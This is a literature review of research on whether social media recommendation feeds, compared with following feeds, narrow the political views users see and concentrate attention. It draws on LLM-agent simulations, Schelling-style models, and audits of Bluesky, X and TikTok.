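Two other changes, showing agents more posts from the other party and hiding users' biographies, had little effect on whom agents followed. Even the most successful change, a ranking that favoured constructive posts, left agents with a strong preference for their own party.

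### Did the simulation really have no algorithm?

The study attracted headlines such as Richter's *Don't blame the algorithms for online polarization* (2025), a news story in *Science*. Gizmodo's *Researchers Made a Social Media Platform Where Every User Was AI* went further by reporting that the platform had no algorithms for discovering content and no recommended posts.

On the base platform, half of each timeline consisted of popular posts from accounts the agent did not follow. Larooij and Törnberg included these posts as a stand-in for algorithmic amplification, so their conclusion is wrong to refer to "the absence of recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization". The chronological version changed only this half of the timeline.

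The simple popularity algorithm caused much of the inequality in attention, which fell sharply when the researchers removed the algorithm. The headlines are therefore misleading on this point.

The headlines are better supported on echo chambers. The algorithm picked strangers' posts by popularity, without considering the reader's politics, so personalization could not have created a filter bubble. Agents had the chance to follow people from the other party but mostly chose not to. Removing the popularity ranking did not make them more willing.

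The simulation did not include a feed limited to followed accounts. Such a feed might have divided the network even more, because agents would have discovered strangers only through reposts.

### Can language models stand in for people?

If the division comes from the agents' choices, the result depends on whether GPT-4o-mini chooses accounts as a person would. Language models probably give party too much weight. *LLMs generate structurally realistic social networks but overestimate political homophily* (2024) compared generated networks with published figures for real ones. Two methods of prompting a model to form ties consistently produced too much political homophily. According to the study, simulations on such networks could show unrealistic polarization and lead researchers to the wrong remedies.

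Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, checked the networks around individual people. They gave five language models 100 personas based on respondents to an American election survey and asked the models to choose each persona's friends from among the others. The respondents had reported, on a five-point scale, how many of their real friends and family were Democrats or Republicans.

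Three of the models, including both versions of Llama, gave personas too many friends from their own party and too few from the other. The larger Llama model was off by more than a point on both counts. The other two models mainly gave people too few Republican friends, even when the persona was Republican. With some models, the network became more politically divided just because the persona's description mentioned their vote first.

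Tonin and colleagues did not test GPT-4o-mini, and people choose their families and friends differently from the accounts they follow. Still, their results weaken one of Larooij and Törnberg's checks. Larooij and Törnberg repeated the base simulation with a Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 and found the same general patterns, but this offers little reassurance if language models share a tendency to exaggerate partisanship.

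Networks of language-model agents can overstate some signs of echo chambers and understate others. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined a social network whose users are all such agents. The network's follower graph was much more polarized than that of a human network used for comparison, but the politics of connected users were less closely correlated than in the human network.

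Simulated users have also had some success at reproducing human behavior. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a study with a co-author at Meta, showed 13,835 agents real posts from X. Adding verified news to their feeds increased their engagement with news, as it had in a comparable experiment on people. But this success may not extend to deciding whom to follow, which is a different task from reacting to a news story.

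Larooij and Törnberg are aware of the problem, and titled their 2025 review of the field *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*. Gizmodo raises a further difficulty. The language models were trained on data from people whose online behaviour had already been influenced by algorithms for years, so even a simulation with no recommended posts would not show how people behave in a world without recommendation.

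The E–I index of −0.84 is therefore probably too extreme. The simulation could also underestimate how much a new feed would change real people's choices, because an agent that chooses whom to follow mainly by party will follow its own side whatever the feed shows. The exaggeration matters less for the results on attention, which depend more on how often popular posts appear than on the agents' politics.

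### How tolerant users can still sort themselves

The model in *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* (Törnberg, 2026) uses no language models or strongly partisan users. It adapts the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of residential segregation, in which people who accept being in a minority still end up in divided neighbourhoods.

The model places 2,000 users at random in 20 online communities. Each user holds one of two opinions, which never changes. The simulation then repeats the following steps:

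1. It picks a user at random and shows them ten random members of their community.
2. It counts how many of the ten share the user's opinion.
3. If the share is at or below a tolerance threshold, the user moves to another community chosen at random. Otherwise, the user stays.

With a threshold of 10%, users leave only if at most one of the ten people agrees with them. They do not look for a friendlier community and may land in a worse one. The communities still become almost completely segregated. In Schelling's original model, this normally requires a threshold of about 30%.

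A small example shows why. If a share p of the community agrees with a user, the chance that the user leaves is:

P(leave) = (1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹

The first term is the chance that none of the ten agree, and the second is the chance that exactly one does. In an evenly split community, they add up to 11/1,024, or about 1.1%. Each user gets about 50 turns during the simulation, so roughly four in ten would leave at least once even if the community stayed evenly split.

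Now imagine a community with 100 members, red and blue, in which red gains a small majority by chance. The formula gives these results for a round in which everyone has one turn:

| Blue–red split | Chance that a blue user leaves | Chance that a red user leaves | Expected departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.5 blue, 0.5 red |
| 40–60 | 4.6% | 0.2% | 1.9 blue, 0.1 red |
| 30–70 | 14.9% | 0.01% | 4.5 blue, almost no red |
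| 20–80 | 37.6% | Almost zero | 7.5 blue, almost no red |

At 40–60, a blue user is about 28 times as likely to leave as a red one. If one new blue user and one new red user replace the two who leave, the community loses about one blue member and gains about one red member per round. By 30–70, the change is more than twice as fast, because each departure makes the remaining blue users more likely to leave.

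A blue user who leaves a mostly red community for another one like it will probably leave again, but one who moves to a mostly blue community will stay and add to its majority. Random moves therefore end up sorting people by opinion.

Personalization can interrupt this process. Törnberg adds a filter that reserves some of the ten places for people who agree with the user. If it reserves one place, a blue user in the 40–60 community leaves only if all nine others disagree, and the chance of leaving falls from 4.6% to 1.0%. If it reserves two, the user always sees at least two people who agree and never leaves.

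Users may then see more disagreement than they would without the filter. In an evenly split community with two reserved places, on average six of the ten people agree with the user and four disagree. If the community had segregated completely, all ten would agree. But if the filter reserved all ten places, the community would stay mixed and its members would still never see anyone who disagrees with them.

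The result also depends heavily on the assumption that users leave when they see too little agreement, which the filter directly prevents. Despite the paper's title, the users do have some preference about the people around them. In an earlier version, *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (2025), Törnberg describes the rule for leaving as a weak preference for similar people.

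To see whether real users behave this way, Törnberg analysed comments from 2008 to 2015 in r/MensRights, a Reddit community that had become more uniform over time. A computer model measured how far each user's language was from the community's average each month. Of the users closest to the average, 13.5% stopped posting for at least six months, compared with 20.0% of those furthest from it. This fits the predicted behaviour, but unusual language may reflect a different topic or style, and people stop posting for many reasons.

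### Why the cascade does not apply to following feeds

The model describes groups, which work differently from following feeds. When a blue user leaves a mostly red forum, the remaining blue users have one fewer ally. But when Ana unfollows Ben, other people's feeds stay the same, so nobody else has a new reason to unfollow him. In the earlier version of the paper, Törnberg concludes that networks such as X, Bluesky and Facebook are unlikely to undergo the cascade or to become more uniform than their users want.

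The model shows that echo chambers can form without recommendation algorithms, but it does not support the claim that following feeds cause them on real platforms. How one-sided those feeds become depends on how strongly people prefer their own side, and language models seem to exaggerate that preference.

In an interview with Ars Technica, quoted by Il Sole 24 Ore, Törnberg suggested one remedy: replacing social networks with some kind of spatial or group-based model to stop a few users from dominating. That might spread attention more evenly, but in his own simulation, groups were especially prone to dividing by opinion.

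Just as in a group, a conservative who leaves a mostly progressive platform makes it slightly more progressive for everyone who remains. Törnberg notes that platforms now attract different political audiences and calls these platforms "echo platforms", a term that also appears in the subtitle of *Ideological Fragmentation of the Social Media Ecosystem* (2024).

### Political uniformity on Bluesky

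Bluesky is a good place to look for this effect because it has a newest-first following feed and many of its users came from Twitter. For *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025), Salloum, Iannucci and colleagues collected activity on the platform between December 2024 and May 2025. They selected ten political topics and used a language model to judge each user's position from up to ten English-language posts the user had written or reposted.

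| Topic | Majority position | Neutral | Minority position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump administration | 82% opposed | 17% | 1% |
| Elon Musk | 80% opposed | 20% | 1% |
| Russia and Ukraine | 71% for Ukraine | 29% | 1% |
| LGBTQ+ rights | 75% in favour | 20% | 5% |
| Diversity programmes | 53% in favour | 27% | 20% |

The figures are rounded, and the researchers checked only samples of the model's judgments, which were less reliable for sarcasm and very short posts. But such errors are unlikely to hide a large group of Trump supporters.

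The small minorities were also isolated. Salloum and colleagues measured separation with a version of the E–I index that adjusts for group size, where higher scores mean greater separation, up to 1. The score was 0.74 for the Trump administration and 0.90 for Russia and Ukraine. However, these scores come from reposts, which people mostly use to share things they like. Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026), in *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation*, criticize echo chamber studies for failing to distinguish friendly interactions from hostile ones. Two groups that never repost each other may still argue in the replies.

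Another measure shows a strong but less extreme left-wing majority. Among users who had shared at least five links to websites with a political rating, *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) classified 75% as left-leaning, 18% as centrist and 7% as right-leaning. People who share articles from right-leaning websites do not necessarily support Trump, which may explain part of the difference.

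When a population is this one-sided, the design of the feed makes little difference to the range of opinion users see. Someone who followed 100 random participants in Bluesky's discussion of the Trump administration would get about 82 opponents, 17 neutral users and one supporter. A recommendation feed that picked random posts from the same people would have about the same mix if they all posted equally often. Homophily can narrow the feed further, but not by much, because most participants already share the same view.

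### How much is self-selection?

Bluesky is most likely uniform because of who joined it. Salloum and colleagues note that a wave of users left X after the American election in November 2024. They suggest that people with different politics may increasingly be moving to separate platforms, such as Trump's Truth Social on the right. A similar pattern appeared earlier on Gab, a lightly moderated platform where research cited in *Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform Analyses* (2026) found mainly far-right discussion.

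There is some direct evidence that politics affected who moved. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) followed 206,898 Twitter users and found that their publicly stated positions on artificial intelligence, affirmative action and Twitter's management were related to early adoption of Bluesky. The analysis controlled for demographic and behavioural differences but did not infer whether users were on the left or right.

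The "contagion" in the title means people join as their contacts do. This makes it harder to separate self-selection from the effect of following networks. If Ana's contacts on Twitter were mostly progressive and she followed them to Bluesky, her old network helped determine who joined Bluesky. Twitter's following feed could then have contributed to Bluesky's uniformity before anyone opened an account there.

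Still, self-selection probably explains most of it. A following feed can hide Bluesky's conservatives from its progressives, but it cannot easily explain why so few conservatives post there. Some may have joined and left after finding themselves outnumbered, as in Törnberg's model, but the published figures do not distinguish them from people who never joined. Salloum and colleagues also leave open how much Bluesky's algorithms contribute to the separation between groups. Comparing the same people's networks on Twitter and Bluesky, and recording who later left, would help separate these causes.

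Mastodon's structure is even closer to Törnberg's model, because it consists of independently run servers with their own rules. *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025) interviewed eleven users and found that they chose a home server for its community and moderation policy. Six praised the friendly atmosphere, which the researchers attribute largely to this choice. Users could sort themselves into servers by politics, as they do into the simulated communities, but they can also follow people on other servers, which weakens the resemblance. The interviews did not measure political opinions, and there is no count for Mastodon comparable to those for Bluesky.

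## Which feed concentrates attention on accounts with many followers

In a newest-first following feed, a post can reach the author's followers and the followers of anyone who reposts it. In *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky*, Failla, Mesina and Rossetti (2026) analysed 173 million likes, reposts, replies and quotes from Bluesky's first eight months in 2023. In 62.3% of these interactions, the user already followed the author. In another 12.2%, the user didn't follow the author but followed an account that had already reposted or quoted the post. Reposts and quotes could therefore account for about one interaction for every five that users had with authors they followed, although the researchers could not see how each post reached the user.

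Reposts extend everyone's reach but don't close the gap between large and small accounts. If 1% of an author's followers repost each post, and each reposter has 200 followers, an author with 10,000 followers gets 100 reposts, which reach up to 20,000 more people. An author with 100 followers gets one repost, which reaches up to 200 more people, so the larger author still has a hundred times the audience.

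Ranking by popularity gives more exposure to posts that get early reactions. Suppose a recommendation feed shows two equally good posts to ten people each, and by luck one gets three likes and the other gets one. The feed then shows the first post to a thousand more people, some of whom also like it, and stops showing the second, regardless of how many followers either account has.

Follower counts can affect how a post is ranked if only followers see it at first. If 1% of followers like a post, an author with 10,000 followers gets 100 likes and an author with 100 followers gets one. Ranking by total likes would put the more-followed author first, even for someone who follows both, but ranking by likes per view would treat them equally.

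### Six ranking rules in a simulation

Morini and colleagues tested these mechanisms on 1,000 simulated users over 30 simulated days. Every hour, some users become active. An active user publishes a post 30% of the time, comments on one 50% of the time and reacts to one 20% of the time. To comment or react, the user picks a post at random from a feed of 12 posts from the past 36 hours. The posts do not differ in quality, so differences in exposure come from the ranking rule, the network and luck.

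The network has a few hubs, as real social networks do. Users have about 20 connections on average, but the best-connected user has 182. All connections are mutual, so each user has as many followers as accounts they follow.

Three of the six rules draw on the whole platform, and three favour followed accounts. The popularity rules give a post two points for each reaction and one for each comment. The combined score adds several signals, including how recent the post is, whether the user follows its author and how often the user has liked that author's posts. The table gives averages over ten runs. Comments count as posts because they can also appear in feeds.

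| Ranking rule | Gini, posts | Posts shown at least once | Gini, creators | Creators shown at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole platform, newest first | 0.68 | 38.5% | 0.32 | 99.6% |
| Whole platform, most popular first | 0.99 | 1.8% | 0.85 | 29.2% |
| Whole platform, collaborative filtering | 0.20 | 99.4% | 0.26 | 100% |
| Followed accounts favoured, newest first | 0.57 | 93.1% | 0.37 | 100% |
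| Followed accounts favoured, most popular first | 0.84 | 74.3% | 0.73 | Almost 100% |
| Followed accounts favoured, combined score | 0.46 | 97.6% | 0.43 | 100% |

Exposure is by far the most unequal under platform-wide popularity ranking. Fewer than two posts in a hundred appear in anyone's feed, and more than two-thirds of creators are never shown. When posts are two hours old, the correlation between their popularity so far and their later exposure is already 0.98. Since users react at random, luck determines which posts become popular. The creators who get the most exposure are no more likely to be well connected than others, because the ranking ignores who follows whom.

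When the same ranking favours followed accounts, many more posts circulate, because each post competes mainly with others from the same user's connections. Early popularity also matters less, with a correlation that peaks at about 0.77. But the best-connected creators have a large advantage, because their posts enter more feeds, collect more reactions and then rank higher in those feeds. The share of users who see at least one of their posts is up to about 40 percentage points higher than in the newest-first version of the same feed. Creators with few or average connections generally lose reach.

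A feed can therefore concentrate attention without favouring large accounts. Platform-wide popularity ranking does the first, while popularity ranking among followed accounts does both.

When posts are shown newest first, favouring followed accounts makes creators' exposure only slightly more unequal (0.37, compared with 0.32 without it). The difference would probably be larger in a feed that showed only followed accounts, because at least 40% of the slots in this one can go to any account on the platform. Collaborative filtering spreads exposure more evenly than any other rule because it bases each user's recommendations on a different set of similar users.

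### What changes on a larger or older platform

Morini and colleagues also ran the simulation with 10,000 users, which made most of the rules more unequal:

| Ranking rule | Gini, creators (1,000 users) | Gini, creators (10,000 users) | Creators shown at least once (10,000 users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole platform, newest first | 0.32 | 0.71 | 45% |
| Whole platform, most popular first | 0.85 | 0.99 | 3% |
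| Whole platform, collaborative filtering | 0.26 | 0.25 | 100% |
| Followed accounts favoured, newest first | 0.37 | 0.58 | 100% |
| Followed accounts favoured, most popular first | 0.73 | 0.93 | 88% |
| Followed accounts favoured, combined score | 0.43 | 0.41 | 100% |

Ten times as many users write roughly ten times as many posts, but each feed still shows only 12. If everyone sees the same newest posts, most posts disappear before anyone sees them. At this size, favouring followed accounts makes newest-first feeds more equal (0.58 against 0.71), the reverse of the result for 1,000 users.

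Popularity ranking among followed accounts becomes almost as unequal as the platform-wide version. This result may not carry over to real platforms, because the simulation keeps network density constant as the platform grows. Users have about 20 connections each on the small platform and 198 on the larger one, and would have about 20,000 on a platform with a million members. Real users follow far fewer accounts, so the pools their feeds draw from should overlap less than in the simulation.

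Running the simulation for longer reverses which of the two popularity rules concentrates attention more. After 90 days on the small platform, the creator Gini for platform-wide popularity falls from 0.85 to 0.64, while the Gini for the version that favours followed accounts barely changes, at about 0.71. Under platform-wide popularity, new posts keep rising by luck, so more creators eventually get attention. The version that favours followed accounts keeps promoting the same well-connected people.

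The simulation leaves out most of what makes people choose one post over another. Its users have no tastes and don't pay more attention to the top of the feed. They can't repost, and creators don't learn what succeeds. The network has no political camps. It also never changes, so popular creators can't gain followers, whereas on a real platform, recommendations of whom to follow can make the largest accounts larger.

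The missing tastes matter most for collaborative filtering. If many people like the same popular posts, the system will find those posts in many users' histories and recommend them widely. Morini and colleagues cite earlier research in which collaborative filtering favoured popular items, and they attribute their own result partly to the random reactions. Collaborative filtering therefore probably spreads attention less equally on a real platform than in the table.

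The result for popularity is more robust because it follows from the ranking rule itself. Inequality in followers and reposts also fell in Larooij and Törnberg's language-model simulation when the feed ordered posts by time instead of popularity. However, modern platforms usually rank posts by how they predict each user will respond, which doesn't necessarily favour posts with the most total likes.

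### Twitter's two feeds compared

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) compared the algorithmic and chronological Twitter feeds of the same people. It reanalysed data from an earlier study, which had recorded both feeds at the same moments for each of 806 Americans in February 2023. Most participants were on the left, so the main analysis matched the 188 on the right with 188 similar people on the left.

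The researchers linked each participant to every account whose posts appeared in their feed, directly or through a repost. Degree centralization, which here measures how much exposure centers on one account, was 0.24 in the chronological feed and 0.46 in the algorithmic one.

Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter the previous October, accounts for nearly all of this difference. The measure adds up the gaps between the most widely shown account and all the others. Most accounts reached only one or two participants, so the score is close to the share of participants who saw the top account. That was Musk's in both feeds:

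| Account | Participants reached, chronological feed | Participants reached, algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 94 of 376 (25%) | 179 of 376 (48%) |
| President of the United States (@POTUS) | 74 (20%) | 68 (18%) |

Without Musk, centralization would have been about 0.19 in the chronological feed and 0.18 in the algorithmic one, by a rough calculation from these counts. Efstratiou and colleagues also name Musk as the likely main driver.

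The algorithmic feeds also seem to have concentrated attention somewhat on accounts other than Musk's. They contained about half as many different accounts as the chronological feeds (11,800 against 22,900). The nine accounts ranked just below Musk made up about 2.4% of all links between participants and accounts, compared with 1.3% in the chronological feeds. These comparisons are less certain because the algorithmic feeds also contained fewer posts.

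The algorithm did not favour large accounts in general. Among 2,667 accounts that at least three participants followed, the researchers found no link between an account's follower count and how many participants it gained or lost in the algorithmic feed. Some of the accounts that lost the most participants were well-known news organizations. The Associated Press reached 40 fewer participants and The New York Times 33 fewer, while the right-wing commentators Hodgetwins reached 39 more. Large accounts already had an advantage in reach in the chronological feed, and the algorithm neither clearly increased nor reduced it.

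Attention from Musk was most strongly associated with gains. An account that Musk had replied to or reposted since buying Twitter gained about 1.5 more participants than an otherwise similar account. Accounts that posted more conflict-stirring tweets also gained, while those that posted more political tweets or external links lost. Right-leaning accounts gained more than others overall, but this advantage disappeared when the analysis controlled for these factors and verification status.

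Accounts had more politically mixed audiences in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Efstratiou and colleagues linked any two participants who had seen the same account, then calculated how far linked people shared the same politics. This score, called partisan assortativity, was 0.06 in the algorithmic feed and 0.15 in the chronological one.

Musk's prominence may also explain part of this. The 179 participants who saw his posts in the algorithmic feed form 15,931 pairs, 23% of all possible pairs in the sample. The 94 who saw them in the chronological feed form only 6%. One account that reaches both sides can therefore lower assortativity by itself, as the star account that everyone follows does in the toy case. This doesn't mean that either side saw more of the other's arguments.

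The study compared feeds without randomly assigning people to use them, and it covered just over two weeks soon after Twitter changed owners. Musk's exposure may be weak evidence about algorithms on other platforms. The code Twitter published the next month included a label for posts by Musk, although Efstratiou and colleagues think Twitter probably used it for testing and monitoring.

### Recommended accounts on X in 2024

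*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) studied only the posts that X recommends from accounts a user does not follow. The researchers ran a sock-puppet audit, in which 120 accounts they controlled collected 9.8 million posts from their For You feeds over six weeks around the 2024 American election. Thirty accounts followed left-leaning media and politicians, 30 followed right-leaning ones, 30 followed a balance of both, and 30 followed nobody. None of the 120 accounts liked, shared or replied to anything.

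For the three groups of test accounts that followed others, 56–62% of the feed came from accounts they didn't follow. Real users may see a lower share, since the test accounts followed so few others.

Ye and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally X divided its recommendations among the accounts in each feed. They gave more weight to posts near the top. The average coefficient was above 0.45. It was highest in the feeds of right-leaning accounts and lowest in the feeds of accounts that followed nobody. X spread its recommendations more widely when it had less information about a user.

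The figure is lower than the 0.85 for platform-wide popularity in the simulation, but the two are not comparable because Morini and colleagues included creators whom nobody saw, while Ye and colleagues counted only accounts that X had recommended at least once. Including the millions of accounts that never appeared would have pushed Ye and colleagues' coefficient close to 1.

Ye and colleagues list 67 of the accounts that X recommended most, and 47 of them had more than a million followers. The median was about 1.5 million, and Musk had 203 million. Six had fewer than 100,000, including a shoe brand and a reporter with 2,846 followers. The list shows that X often recommends large accounts to people who don't follow them, but not that follower count is the reason, because large accounts may also write posts that more people like.

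The recommendations also matched the puppets' politics. Compared with balanced puppets, left-leaning puppets saw more of left-leaning commentators and less of right-leaning ones, and the reverse was true for right-leaning puppets. Puppets that followed nobody saw more from the right than from the left. Of the exposure they got from their 20 most recommended accounts, 30% came from right-leaning accounts and 13% from left-leaning ones.

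This doesn't contradict the lower assortativity in Twitter's algorithmic feed, because the two studies made different comparisons. Ye and colleagues compared a left-leaning puppet's recommendations with those of a balanced puppet and did not collect a chronological feed. The left-leaning puppet followed only Democrats and left-leaning media, so its following feed would have been almost entirely one-sided. The audit therefore shows that recommendations reflect whom a user follows, but it doesn't show that they are narrower than a following feed.

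### Follower count and views on TikTok

*Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) used records of 9.2 million video views supplied by 347 TikTok users. For the median user, about 10% of recommended videos came from followed accounts. Videos from accounts that users did not follow were considerably more popular across the platform than videos from accounts they followed.

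Followers should therefore matter less to a creator's reach in a recommendation feed than in a following feed. The best direct figure comes from *#TulsaFlop* (2020), a study of TikTok activity around Donald Trump's campaign rally in Tulsa. The correlation between a video's plays and its author's follower count was 0.48, so follower count accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in plays. The correlation between plays and likes was 0.86. The study interprets this difference as evidence that videos spread mainly through engagement. However, users have to see a video before they can like it, so plays and likes would rise together even if TikTok didn't use likes to recommend videos.

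Views also vary widely among a single creator's videos, which is another sign that follower count doesn't determine them. According to Ye and colleagues' summary, *Fifteen Seconds of Fame* (2022) found that the top 20% of an account's videos receive more than 70% of its views. An account's follower count changes slowly, so it can't explain most of these differences. In a newest-first following feed, each video would be eligible to appear in about the same number of users' feeds.

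By contrast, *Slapping Cats, Bopping Heads, and Oreo Shakes* (2021) found that follower count was the most reliable of the features it tested for distinguishing viral TikTok videos from others. Creators with more than 10,000 followers were more likely to produce a viral video. This is compatible with the earlier result, since follower count can explain less than a quarter of the variation and still be more reliable than the other features. But the study found its videos through TikTok's search, which may favour popular creators, and it defined viral videos by their likes.

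Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because people follow creators after seeing a successful video. A creator may have a million followers because of past hits, and get new hits because the videos are good. In *Political supply on TikTok*, a conference presentation based on 3.6 billion American posts, Guinaudeau, Rutherford and colleagues (2025) conclude that follower counts reflect attention but don't drive it. Separating the effect of follower count from that of video quality would require an experiment, such as posting identical videos from accounts of different sizes.

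Attention can be very unequal even when it is only weakly linked to follower count. Guinaudeau and colleagues found that a small elite of creators gets an extreme share of attention on political TikTok, which they call an "attention oligopoly". Of the videos studied in *#TulsaFlop*, 86% had 1,000 plays or fewer, and 37% had 100 or fewer. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025) collected nearly every video posted worldwide during one hour in April 2024, about 5 million, and found an average of roughly 2,500 views. If most of these videos also got fewer than 1,000 views, a small number of hits must have raised the average.

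TikTok thus seems to resemble the simulation's platform-wide popularity ranking, with attention going to a few winners and only moderately linked to existing follower counts. But the evidence is thin. The two studies that measured follower count directly are more than five years old, and none of this research compares TikTok's For You page with its Following page or covers Instagram Reels or YouTube Shorts. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026), which tracked 2,753 videos every hour, also notes that view counts combine the effects of the algorithm and the audience's behaviour, which only TikTok's internal records could separate.

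### Inequality on Bluesky and Mastodon

Judging by Bluesky, following feeds do not spread attention evenly. *I'm in the Bluesky Tonight* (2024) mapped the connections between 4.1 million accounts and found that a few accounts had most of the followers, while the vast majority had only a few.

The inequality has since grown. In *The Rise of Bluesky*, which covers August 2023 to February 2025, Seckin, Silva and colleagues (2025) found that the Gini coefficient of follower counts rose strongly as new users arrived after the American election in November 2024. Prominent influencers and news organizations moved from X in the same period, and some probably brought their audiences along. Much of the inequality on Bluesky may therefore have begun on X.

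Attention on Twitter was very unequal even before the platform introduced a ranked feed. *Attention Inequality in Social Media* (2016) calls this inequality "staggering" and compares it with that of American wealth, which has a Gini coefficient of about 0.8. A few accounts can evidently dominate without a ranking algorithm.

Follower counts are an indirect measure of attention, since an account with a million followers gets none if it never posts. They measure it better on Bluesky than on TikTok, because about three-quarters of the Bluesky interactions that Failla and colleagues studied were with posts written or reposted by accounts the user followed. That figure comes from 2023, when Bluesky was much smaller.

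Bluesky's custom feeds, which anyone can create, favour authors who have appeared in them before, and these are not necessarily the accounts with the most followers. In *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, Wang and Singhal (2026) compared where posts with identical text and similar age, but different authors, appeared in 250 public feeds. In a third of the matched sets, one copy made a feed's top 50 while another did not. Newcomers to a feed who had more followers than a previously featured author still lost 74% of direct comparisons.

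Custom feeds also receive unequal attention. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) found that half of the 49,069 feeds with at least one subscriber had three or fewer subscribers, while the most popular had 50,757. A creator whose posts appear in one of the few large feeds gains far more exposure than one whose posts appear in a typical feed.

There is almost no evidence about how concentrated attention is on Mastodon. The closest measure comes from *Exploring Platform Migration Patterns between Twitter and Mastodon* (2023), which studied people who had moved between the two networks. It divided 5,817 users into nine occupational groups and measured which groups got the most response. The most popular users came from a wider mix of occupations on Mastodon than on Twitter. This is weak evidence about individual accounts, because a few users could get most of the attention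 even if they came from all nine groups.

### Comparisons across platforms

*"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato, 2025) compares platforms indirectly, using the monthly earnings of about 105,000 creators in 2018, 2021 and 2024 on Patreon, a site where fans pay creators for extra content. Patreon does little to help creators find an audience, so those who use only one social network probably attract most of their subscribers from that network.

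The researchers describe inequality with a power law, in which the probability of earning an amount *x* is proportional to *x* to the power −α. A lower α means more very high earners relative to the rest. To connect this with recommendation, they use a simple model of how attention accumulates. With probability γ, the next view goes to a random creator. Otherwise, it goes to a creator in proportion to the views each already has. This gives:

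α = 1 + 1 / (1 − γ)

If half of all views go to random creators, γ is 0.5 and α is 3. If none do, α falls to 2. Half of the creators who reach a given level of attention then also reach twice that level, compared with a quarter when α is 3.

Twitter had the most equal distribution, and Strauss and colleagues suggest that its long reliance on the follower graph may be the reason. On Instagram, the power-law exponent α fell from about 2.1 in 2021 to 1.84 in 2024, as recommended posts from strangers became more common. This implies that, among the high earners the power law describes, the share earning at least ten times the group's minimum rose from about 8% to 14%.

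The timing fits the idea that recommendation concentrates attention, but a change in the kinds of creators who use Patreon, for example, could also explain it. Larger earners often hide their income, so the researchers had to estimate it from subscriber numbers and other details. Their model also can't produce an α below 2, yet the estimates for Instagram, YouTube, Twitch and Facebook are all lower. Something besides the mix of random and popularity-based attention must contribute to inequality on those platforms.

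Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, doubt that feed design makes much difference to how concentrated attention is. They measured likes, comments and similar reactions on X, YouTube and Gab, with some YouTube data going back to 2006, and found that inequality in these reactions stayed fairly stable on each platform. They suggest that limits on people's attention produce this inequality whatever the design.

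However, their method may miss some of a feed's effects. They calculated the Gini coefficient on the logarithm of each user's typical number of reactions. On that scale, a rise from 10,000 likes to 100,000 counts about as much as a rise from 10 to 100, so growing dominance by the very largest accounts would barely raise the coefficient. The coefficient can also stay the same when entirely different accounts get the most attention, for example if the Associated Press loses reach and a provocative commentator gains it.

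## Which feed narrows the opinions users see on Twitter and X

X gives every user both a recommendation feed, For You, and a Following feed. Researchers can compare the posts each feed shows to the same person, which makes X, and Twitter before it, a good place to test whether recommendation narrows the range of opinions people see.

An algorithm could favour one side's posts for everyone, or it could show each side more of its own posts. Only the second puts both sides in filter bubbles. If For You gave every user more right-wing posts, conservatives would see a narrower range of opinion, while most progressives would see a wider one. Studies therefore need to record the politics of users as well as posts.

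### Three ways to compare feeds

In a platform experiment, the company randomly assigns users to one feed or the other. The groups start out alike, so a later difference between them most likely comes from the feed. But companies rarely run such experiments for publication, and they control what outsiders learn.

The best-known example is *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (2022), in which Huszár and colleagues from Twitter and several universities used an experiment with about two million users. They introduced the amplification ratio, which compares how many users saw a set of tweets in each feed. Later studies write it as a percentage change, so a ratio of 1.5 becomes +50%. As Efstratiou and colleagues summarize the results, the algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but there was no evidence that it amplified extreme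 groups. Researchers can use the ratio to show that an algorithm favours one side, but they can't tell from it alone whether the extra views came from conservatives, progressives or both.

Outside researchers can ask volunteers to install a browser extension, then record what the For You and Following feeds would show each of them at the same moment. Because this compares two feeds for the same person, differences between people can't explain the result. However, volunteers may differ from typical users, and a snapshot misses slow changes. The algorithm also influences the Following feed, since people follow accounts they discovered in For You.

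In a sock-puppet audit, such as the one by Ye and colleagues, researchers decide whom each account follows and what it does. This lets them change one thing at a time, which is impossible with real users. But an account that never likes anything is unrealistic and gives the recommender little data, so the audit shows how the algorithm responds to a list of followed accounts, not to months of a real person's clicks.

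Most of these comparisons measure two changes together. For You reorders posts from followed accounts and adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so a difference between the feeds reflects both changes unless the researchers look only at posts from followed accounts.

### The effect of whom a user follows

In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) compared the influence of the algorithm with that of the user's own network. They created 20 automated accounts before the 2022 American midterm elections. Each began by following one Senate candidate, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, and then followed up to twelve more accounts a day. Half of the automated accounts chose from people their existing contacts had retweeted, and the other half from Twitter's suggestions. Twitter restricted two of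 the automated accounts, leaving 18 for analysis.

By November, five of the 18 accounts had mostly left-leaning networks, five had mostly right-leaning ones, and eight had a mixture. Twice a day from 2 to 25 November, the researchers recorded the first 50 tweets in each account's two feeds, 90,544 tweets in total. They scored each tweet's author from −1 (left) to 1 (right) based on whom that author retweeted.

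Accounts with right-leaning networks saw authors who scored 1.54 points higher, on average, than accounts with left-leaning networks did. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed raised the score by 0.12 points, so the gap between networks was about 13 times as large as the gap between feeds.

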